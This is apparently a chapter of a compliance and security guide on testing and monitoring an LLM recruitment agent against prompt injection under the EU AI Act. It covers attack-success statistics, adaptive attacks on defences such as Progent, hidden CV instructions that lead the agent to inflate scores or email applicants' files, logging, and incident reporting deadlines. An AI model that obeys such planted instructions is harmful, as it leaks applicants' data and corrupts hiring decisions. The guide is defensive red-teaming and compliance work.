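Testers should know which defences are in place and look for their weakest part. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a good test of Progent, a defence that checks an agent's actions against fixed rules. A language model helps to write those rules, so the testers targeted that model rather than the rule checker. They ran the same tasks under three conditions: no defence with a standard attack, Progent with the standard attack, and Progent with the adapted attack. Comparing the first two shows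 what the defence achieves, and comparing the last two shows how much of that benefit remains when the attacker knows about the defence.

Testers who only want successful attacks tend to repeat whatever worked first, so Damianakis and Psounis also count how many of 34 known types of technique succeed at least once. With the same number of attempts, one search method broke 67% of scenarios using 20 types, while another broke 43% using 31. A provider needs both figures because one technique that the developers overlooked is enough for an attacker. However, Damianakis and Psounis drew up the list themselves and used it both to write their attacks and to count them, which gives their own program an advantage on this measure. They added checks that don't rely on the list.

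### What a clean result supports

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n.

| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
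| 30 | 10% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A company with 300 clean trials can therefore write "below 1%" in its documentation, but not "zero". One successful attack in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the company would need about 475 trials in total, with no further successful attacks, to get back to 1%. It can't rerun the test until it gets a clean set. If it repairs the fault, it has a new system and has to start counting again.

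The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic found no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. The result is strong, but it applies to browser tasks like those tested. Results for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 differed widely between coding and a graphical interface, so the recruitment agent's provider can't assume the Opus 5 result holds for its own agent.

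The trials must also be independent, and many test sets contain fewer independent trials than they appear to. If the company inserts ten attack texts into 30 CVs each, it has 300 trials but only ten attacks. If success depends entirely on the wording and all ten attacks fail, the upper bound on the attack success rate is still 26%.

Using each attack text only once causes the opposite problem, because a model's output varies between runs. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although attacks on the more resistant models still worked at least half the time. If a text works half the time, one trial has a 50% chance of missing it, and three trials have a 12.5% chance. A reasonable minimum would be 300 different texts, each run three times.

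Even in a large sample, the measured attack success rate depends on who is attacking. Dziemian and colleagues report a rate of 4.82% for agents that use tools, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. That interval covers only chance variation across a huge number of attempts. It excludes the larger uncertainty about who was attacking, since a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

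### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%.

The formula can be compared with published measurements. Those for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

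| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates attack success in all four rows, probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. If half of them were unbreakable and attacks on the other half succeeded 9.4% of the time, the average success rate would be 4.7% per attempt, but 100 attempts at each scenario would still break only half of them.

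Repeated attacks are more likely to succeed if the attacker learns from failures. Suppose the chance of success starts at 1% and doubles after every 25 failures, because the attacker works out what the agent ignores. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 98%, compared with 63% if the chance per attempt stays at 1%. In the Gray Swan competition, successes against several models rose sharply between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and reused it.

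Since either effect can dominate, the company should measure the attack success rate at the full budget it assumes the attacker has. The formula is useful for a first estimate and for showing managers why a 1% success rate per attempt may be too high.

### Setting an acceptance threshold

The Act gives no figure for what counts as "appropriate", so the company has to set its own limits and justify them, preferably before testing shows which ones the product would pass. A single limit for the whole agent makes little sense, because failures such as a misbooked interview and a leaked file differ too much.

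Severity and reversibility come first. The following limits are suggestions for the recruitment agent and have no legal status.

| Result of a successful attack | Can the company undo it? | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' files or tokens leave the company | No | Any success in testing blocks the release |
| An applicant receives a false rejection | Partly; the applicant may already have accepted another job | Below 0.1% per attempt, and a recruiter approves each rejection |
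| An inflated score | Yes, if someone notices before the shortlist is final | Below 1% per attempt |
| An interview at the wrong time | Easily | Below 5% per attempt |

The employer can expect about 18 CVs a year to contain instructions for the model. If it accepts one inflated score in five years, or 0.2 a year, the limit for scores is a success rate of 0.2 divided by 18, or about 1.1%. About 300 trials without a successful attack would support that limit. A limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000, which may be a reason to add a human check instead of more testing.

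This calculation works for ordinary applicants but not for one who has practised on a copy of the software. If testers with 200 attempts can inflate the score in a fifth of scenarios, the company should assume that a determined applicant will eventually succeed. The limit then has to apply to what happens next, such as how often recruiters reading the shortlisted CVs miss an inflated score.

No realistic number of trials is enough to show that an agent won't leak files. Even 3,000 attempted attacks without a leak would still be consistent with a leak rate of one in 1,000, and a single leak could expose thousands of people. The main evidence should be a pass-or-fail check that the model reading the CV has no tool that can send data or open anything other than the CV. Attack tests can then be used to find mistakes in that design.

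The state of the art sets a second limit, which changes over time. On a Gray Swan benchmark that Schneier on Security cites, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A provider may choose the less resistant model, perhaps because its other measures leave an attacker little to gain. But once better options are widely available, it needs to record why it chose that model. One developer's best result doesn't by itself establish a "generally acknowledged" state of the art, so a provider need not switch models whenever one sets a new record.

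A team whose release depends on staying below a strict limit of 1% has an incentive to choose lenient testers. Someone outside the product team should therefore set the attacker's budget and sign off the result.

### When to test again

A test result applies only to the combination of model, tools, permissions and prompts that was tested. Changing any of these can invalidate the result, even if the change is meant as an improvement. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Training the model to recognise planted instructions in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions in text that a user pasted. For the recruitment agent, such an update could make CVs from the applicant tracking system safer but CVs that a recruiter pastes into the chat more dangerous. Testing only CVs from the tracking system would show the improvement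 but not the new risk.

| Trigger | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | All attack and usefulness tests, with testers adapting afresh |
| New tool or wider permission | Access checks for the tool, and the whole attack from CV to mailbox |
| New system prompt or filter | Attack tests, false alarms and usefulness |
| New settings at a service or authorization server | Replay and access tests for the tokens concerned |
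| Three months without a change | Stored attacks, plus techniques published since the last test |

The last row is there because attackers improve even when the product doesn't change. Dziemian and colleagues plan quarterly updates to their competition for this reason. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a more ambitious routine at Google DeepMind, which continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of its models.

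A small company can store every attack that has succeeded and replay the collection overnight before each release to catch old faults that return. But developers will gradually tune the agent to the collection, so the company should keep some attacks hidden from them and bring in fresh testers for each new model. Whether a change counts as a substantial modification under the Act is a separate legal question.

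### Benchmarks under Article 15(2)

With a shared benchmark, providers would not each have to invent their own test. However, Article 15(2), on benchmarks, mentions accuracy, robustness and other performance metrics but not cybersecurity, so resistance to attack fits only under "other". According to Nannini and colleagues, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026. They list supporting standards on evaluating language processing and measuring classification performance, which could help to measure the agent's scoring but not its resistance to a hostile CV.

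Researchers have meanwhile produced several security benchmarks, each with gaps that matter to a provider.

| Work | Useful feature | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 41 scenarios, including whether the agent hides the attack; open test kit | Attacks that unfold over several turns |
| *AgentSecBench* | Equal attacks for every defence, with harmless pairs | Adaptive attacks over several turns, and disguised text |
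| *AutoDojo* | Attacks that adapt to the defence | AgentDojo's largest group of tasks |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Counts the types of technique that work | Where and when an attacker places the text |

None of them creates a presumption of compliance with Article 15, and none includes the recruitment agent's tools or data. A provider can use them to compare models before choosing one, and should then build its own scenarios to test the finished agent. Adapting an open test kit is usually easier than writing scenarios from scratch.

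### Recognising a bad test

Providers often have to rely on a supplier's test report when they can't run a test themselves. A report that lists a fixed set of attacks, but not the number of attempts or whether the attacks were adapted, is a warning sign. Anthropic warns in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, quoted by Damianakis and Psounis, that "fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security".

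An average success rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose testers attack 40 scenarios 25 times each and succeed ten times. The average is 1%, right at the limit for inflated scores. But if all ten successes came from the scenario in which the agent emails another applicant's file, that attack works 40% of the time and the agent is unfit for release. The report should give the result for each scenario and the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded.

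A drop in the average attack success rate can also mislead, because most vulnerabilities may remain. Damianakis and Psounis cite tests with a system called ASPIRE in which the classifier PIGuard reduced attack success more than two other defences did, but removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities.

The third warning sign is a vendor that tests its own filter. Progent's developers attacked their own defence with adapted methods and reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. Adapted attacks are a better test than a static list, but developers may overlook the same weaknesses when attacking a defence as they did when building it. A later test by LaunchSafe Research involved outsiders, but it also replaced GPT-4o, which wrote Progent's rules, with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Any difference in the results could therefore come from the weaker model rather than better attacks.

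Before buying a filter, the software company should ask who wrote the attacks, how many attempts the attackers had, which scenarios failed and how many legitimate CVs the filter blocked. It should also ask for the right to run its own tests and publish the results. A vendor that refuses may have good commercial reasons, but the company must then rely on the vendor's claim for the figure in its own technical documentation.

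## Detecting, reporting and recovering from attacks

Some attacks will succeed against measures that passed every test. What the host program recorded during an attack largely determines how quickly the software company notices it and whether the company can reconstruct what happened.

### What the log must contain

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article prescribes minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so the recruitment agent's provider has to decide which fields to record. Nannini and colleagues list two draft standards on logging that may eventually help, prEN 18229-1 and prEN ISO/IEC 24970.

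Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent's work as an execution path, a sequence of steps that each have a type of action, an input and an output. An investigator needs the whole path, because steps that are harmless alone can add up to a data leak. The log should also identify who asked for the work and whose authority the agent used. For the attack that began with a malicious CV, it might contain these entries:

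| Time | Who asked | Outside text already read | Action | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14:07 | Overnight scoring job | None | Open CV 8841 | Agent's server account | Two pages |
| 02:14:12 | Overnight scoring job | CV 8841 | Open configuration file | Agent's server account | File contents |
| 02:14:19 | Overnight scoring job | CV 8841 | Email an outside address | Mailbox token 3, delegated by recruiter 14 | Sent |

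From the third column, an auditor can see a likely reason why the agent emailed the file and can search for every other task in which the agent read CV 8841.

Each entry also needs to record the versions of the model, system prompt and tools, and a task number that stays the same when another agent takes over. Kaptein and colleagues describe two agents at a bank, one advising clients and one trading, that each keep to their own permissions but together carry confidential information across an internal barrier. Only someone who reads both agents' paths together can detect this.

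The host program should write the log and send it to a server where the agent can't change it. Storage is rarely an obstacle. For example, an agent that processes 2,000 CVs a month and takes eight steps per CV produces 16,000 log entries a month.

### Secrets and personal data in the log

A log of complete requests would contain CVs, private emails and tokens, so the log itself would be worth stealing. Tokens are easy to keep out, because the host program can record an identifier in place of each one.

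Logging personal data involves a harder trade-off. The host program can record an applicant number and a hash instead of the CV's text, which limits the harm if the log leaks. But investigators can't recover a hidden instruction from the hash once the CV is gone. One compromise is to store the full text given to the model for 90 days under tighter access rules, and for longer if the CV is under investigation. With that policy, the text of the certificate firm's planted applications would still have been available when they were discovered after 50 days.

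Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular on data protection, provides otherwise. The GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. The Act doesn't require these logs to contain whole CVs, so providers and deployers can keep short log entries for six months or more and delete the full texts earlier.

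### Warning signs

| Threat | Sign | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Token replay | A token arrives from a new machine, or someone reuses an old refresh token | The agent has moved to another server |
| Confused deputy | The store refuses requests outside the recruiter's rights | A badly worded question |
| Privilege escalation | A program opens a file or requests a permission that its task doesn't need | A software update |
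| Prompt injection | After reading outside text, the agent calls an unusual tool or writes to an unknown address | An applicant has asked for a reply elsewhere |
| Data poisoning | Scores change after a data update | A different mix of applicants |
| Lateral movement | An agent contacts another agent or machine for the first time | A new integration |

A thief who replays a stolen token may leave no trace in the agent's own log, because the thief contacts the mail service directly. The software company and the employer therefore need to arrange access to that service's sign-in records before an attack.

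Flagging every tool call the agent makes after reading outside text is too broad a way to detect attacks on its own. The agent records a score after reading each CV, so this rule would raise 2,000 alarms a month. The rule becomes useful when the host program compares each call with those the task normally needs.

To detect poisoning, the company could rescore 100 reference CVs after each monthly update. Suppose that random variation alone raises 8% of scores, as in the earlier testing example. The company would then expect about eight increases, with a standard deviation of 2.7, and might investigate if there were more than 16. But this check would miss the firm that promotes its payroll certificate. If only five of the reference CVs are for payroll jobs and all five scores rise, the expected total is about 13, which is below the threshold. Yet the chance that random variation would raise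 all five payroll scores is only about three in a million, if the scores vary independently. The company should therefore check each type of job as well as the total.

### The order of response

For an attack through the model, this order works well:

1. Stop the agent with the control program outside it. Where possible, the company should suspend the virtual machine rather than switch it off, because its working memory may still contain the attacker's text.
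2. Revoke every credential the agent could reach, not only the one that caused the alarm.
3. Preserve the logs, including those of the mail service and the authorization server, with copies of the store and the agent's memory. Outside services may delete their records quickly, so the company should request them the same day.
4. Find the affected decisions. These include the scores and rejections of honest applicants who lost a place to a manipulated score.
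5. Restore memory and data from the last clean snapshot.
6. Retest the repaired system with the attack that succeeded and with variations of it.
7. Resume in stages, with new credentials. The agent might score CVs for a week before it sends email again.

If a thief is already using a token from another computer, revocation should come first, because stopping the agent doesn't affect the thief.

The law limits how quickly the provider may repair the system after a serious incident. Under Article 73(6), the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets such alterations broadly, including software updates, configuration changes to the components involved and edits to log files.

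Revoking a token stops an attack and isn't an investigation, so the Act's wording should allow it. Deleting a poisoned memory is riskier, because it may destroy evidence of the cause. The company should copy the affected system before step 5 and tell the authority what it plans to change. Article 73(6) requires the company to inform the authority, but not to wait for its permission.

### Which clocks start

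One attack can trigger duties under four laws. The European Commission sets out the deadlines under the AI Act and NIS2, the EU directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes the Cyber Resilience Act's deadlines for vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
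| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer, first to the provider | Serious incident | Immediately, which the draft guidance interprets as 24 hours |
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Controller, usually the employer | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours to the authority; without undue delay to the people affected if the risk is high |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer | Actively exploited vulnerability | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report 14 days after a fix is available |
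| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer | Severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours, 72 hours, final report a month after the notification |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Essential or important entity | Significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, final report a month after the notification |

These deadlines are outer limits, and the AI Act requires the report "immediately". If the facts are still unclear, the provider can send an incomplete first report. A software company that hosts the agent is usually the employer's processor under the GDPR and must tell the employer about a breach without undue delay. NIS2 covers only certain sectors, so it may apply to a hospital that uses the agent but not to an advertising agency.

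Reports under Article 73 normally go to the national market surveillance authority. Under a new Article 75(1a), added by the European Parliament and Council, they go to the Commission's AI Office instead if it supervises the system. The AI Office would supervise a recruitment agent sold by the developer of the underlying model, but not this one, because its provider uses another company's model.

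Article 73's starting date is unclear. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which don't include Article 73, and Digital Policy Alert lists the reporting duty as having applied to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, and it is hard to see how a provider could breach a duty for high-risk systems before that classification applies. For the recruitment agent, the sensible reading is that reporting starts on 2 December 2027, or later if the exemption for unchanged older systems covers the agent.

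The Cyber Resilience Act allows no such delay. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market.

The Commission has proposed a single entry point for incident reports. White & Case (2026) expects it to have limited impact because it would not cover some of the parallel reporting duties, and warns that one report could lead to proceedings in several member states. The same reform package could change the GDPR's rules on breaches, so a company should check the current text before writing the 72-hour deadline into its procedures.

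### Is a stolen token a "serious incident"?

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or an infringement of Union law "intended to protect fundamental rights". The theft of a mailbox token could normally lead only to the last of these.

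On a literal reading, poor security for a mailbox might easily be reportable, because it may infringe the GDPR, which protects the fundamental right to data protection. But the European Commission's draft limits reporting to infringements that significantly interfere with Charter rights on a large scale. Its recruitment example is a system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

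The harm must also result from "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system". Under the draft, a system malfunctions if it fails to meet the performance stated in its technical documentation. If the software company has documented that tokens never enter the log, and one does, the theft arguably qualifies. A phishing attack that gets the token from an employee without involving the agent probably doesn't.

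| What happened | Serious incident under the draft? |
|---|---|
| The employer revokes the stolen token before anyone uses it | No |
| A thief reads emails from three applicants | Probably not, because the scale is small |
| A thief downloads the correspondence of 20,000 people through a fault in the agent | Arguable, because of the scale |
| Tampering makes the agent reject applicants of one ethnicity | Yes |

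A stolen token that harms nobody is therefore not a serious incident. The draft leaves many successful attacks unreported under the AI Act, including one that inflates a single applicant's score and deprives another of an interview. This spares authorities trivial reports but weakens the early warning system the Commission wants, because a theft without harm may reveal a fault that other employers share. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, see a similar weakness in the duties of model developers. They consider OpenAI's July incident reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be.

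When it is debatable whether an incident must be reported, the provider should send a short initial report. If it decides not to report, it should record its reasons and the date.

### A token theft, day by day

In this invented case, set in 2028, the employer runs the agent on its own server, so the Cyber Resilience Act covers the software. The employer's sector falls under NIS2. The mail service accepts bearer tokens, and nobody has set up a list of permitted addresses.

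| Date and time | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| Monday 6 March | A faulty update makes the agent write complete requests to a log file. They include the mailbox's refresh token and the password needed to use it |
| Friday 10 March, 22:10 | An outsider who has copied the file starts downloading the mailbox |
| Saturday 11 March, 08:45 | An employee on call confirms an alert about a new computer. The employer's clocks start |
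| 08:50 | The employer revokes the refresh token, then stops the agent |
| 09:00 | The employer informs the software company |
| 11:00 | The software company traces the theft to its update. Its clock under the Cyber Resilience Act starts |
| Sunday 12 March, 08:45 | NIS2 early warning due, if the incident is significant |
| Sunday 12 March, 11:00 | Cyber Resilience Act early warning due |
| Tuesday 14 March, 08:45 | GDPR and NIS2 notifications due |
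| Tuesday 14 March, 11:00 | Cyber Resilience Act notification due |
| Thursday 16 March | The software company releases a fix, and the agent passes its tests |
| Friday 17 March | The agent resumes with new credentials |
| Sunday 26 March | AI Act report due, if this is a serious incident |
| Thursday 30 March | Final Cyber Resilience Act report due |
| Friday 14 April | Final NIS2 report due, if the employer sent its notification on 14 March |

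Even after revocation at 08:50, the thief's last access token could work until 09:50 if it has a one-hour lifetime. Investigators therefore have to examine the mail service's records up to then.

Two early warnings are due on a Sunday. Neither needs a full explanation, but someone has to know which authority to contact and have an account on its reporting platform. The employer and the software company should also agree on the basic facts before they report separately, because authorities may compare the two reports.

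The thief downloaded correspondence from 20,000 people, which probably included addresses, career histories and some health details. The employer should assume a high risk and inform the applicants promptly, so they can recognise a fraudulent job offer.

### Three sets of records

A company that has kept its table of threats and measures up to date already has much of the documentation. It then has to put the relevant parts where they belong.

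| Record | Security content | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's technical file | Architecture, tools and permissions; threats, measures and residual risks; dated and signed test reports; planned and completed changes; monitoring plan | Article 11 and Annex IV |
| Instructions for use | Tested and expected level of cybersecurity; known risks; permitted tools; checks the employer must make; how to collect and interpret logs | Article 13 |
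| Employer's own records | Logs; approved users and add-ons; results of manual checks; who can revoke each credential; all personal data breaches, including those it didn't report | Article 26 and GDPR, Article 33(5) |

Some entries, such as the list of people who can revoke credentials, are good practice rather than an explicit duty. Clause 12 of prEN 18282 covers documentation, but until the standard is final, Annex IV is the safer structure for the technical file. The provider must keep that file for ten years after putting the system on the market.

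The European Parliament and Council have allowed small and medium-sized companies, and small mid-caps (the next size up), to provide the Annex IV elements on a simplified form, which the Commission has to create. The form shortens the description, but these companies still have to do the same security work.

The monitoring plan is part of the post-market monitoring system under Article 72, which the provider uses to collect and analyse data about the agent's performance in use. Where relevant, this includes the agent's interaction with other AI systems, such as the scheduling agent. The Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. A provider that waits for the guidance will have little time to negotiate access to the employer's logs.

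### When a change needs a new assessment

Under Article 3(23), a change made after launch is a substantial modification if it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system, or if it affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems in a way the initial assessment didn't foresee or plan. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For recruitment systems, the provider normally carries this out itself, so it has more work to do but doesn't have to wait for an outside assessor.

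| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Shorter token lifetimes | Not substantial |
| A new model version, within limits set and documented at the first assessment | Not substantial if it passes the planned tests |
| A different model with no plan for the change | Substantial if it affects accuracy, robustness or security |
| New write access to the HR database | Probably substantial |
| More notes of a type the provider has already assessed | Probably not substantial |
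| A memory that starts to store claims from CVs | Probably substantial |
| Use of the agent for promotions as well as hiring | Substantial if the assessed purpose covered only hiring |

The provider can reduce uncertainty by describing planned changes in advance. For a new model version, the plan might set a maximum attack success rate and a minimum agreement with recruiters' scores, and rule out any new tools. A plan that said only "We may update the model from time to time" would be too vague to check a particular update against.

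An employer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the changed system under Article 25(1). The instructions for use should therefore identify the changes the employer may make freely. The test for substantial modification differs from the Article 111(2) test for older systems, which refers to "significant changes in their designs", so a change could satisfy one test and not the other.

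### Drift without a release

An agent's behaviour can also change without a released update. Its memory grows, the store receives new applications, and the developer of a model used online may change it without notice. Nannini and colleagues call this runtime behavioural drift and conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act".

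A provider assesses the agent at launch. If the agent's behaviour later changes in ways the provider can't trace, the provider can't tell whether the change was one it had planned for or a substantial modification. It then can't show that the agent in use still meets the requirements it met when it was assessed.

The conclusion depends on what "untraceable" means. If traceability means being able to establish what changed and when, the software company can make the recruitment agent traceable by pinning a downloaded model, saving dated copies of the memory and logging every passage the agent retrieves, so the conclusion doesn't apply. Traceability could instead mean being able to explain why a model gave a particular answer, but that definition is too strict, because hardly any agent built on a language model could then comply, even one that never changed.

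Drift is also hard to distinguish from an agent's normal variation between runs, so the company needs repeated measurements, such as the monthly reference CVs. And it isn't settled whether a new note in memory counts as a change to the system or as new input.

Finally, "cannot" is stronger than the law's wording. Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of security. A small gap in the records of an agent that proposes interview times would not necessarily make it unlawful. The argument is strongest against an agent that writes freely to its own memory, uses an online model without a fixed version and influences who gets a job. Its provider could not reliably reconstruct which system produced last month's scores.

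An agent's security can also deteriorate when the agent itself doesn't change. Mayoral-Vilches argues that one-off assessments under the Cyber Resilience Act go out of date quickly because AI agents can find and exploit flaws, yet only a substantial modification triggers a new assessment. The paper cites data on 3,549 vulnerabilities and exploits in which the median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. Mayoral-Vilches recommends such agents as the remedy and works for a company that develops them, but the figures make annual reviews hard to defend.

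This criticism applies less to the AI Act because its security duty lasts for the system's whole lifecycle, even if the provider never changes the code.
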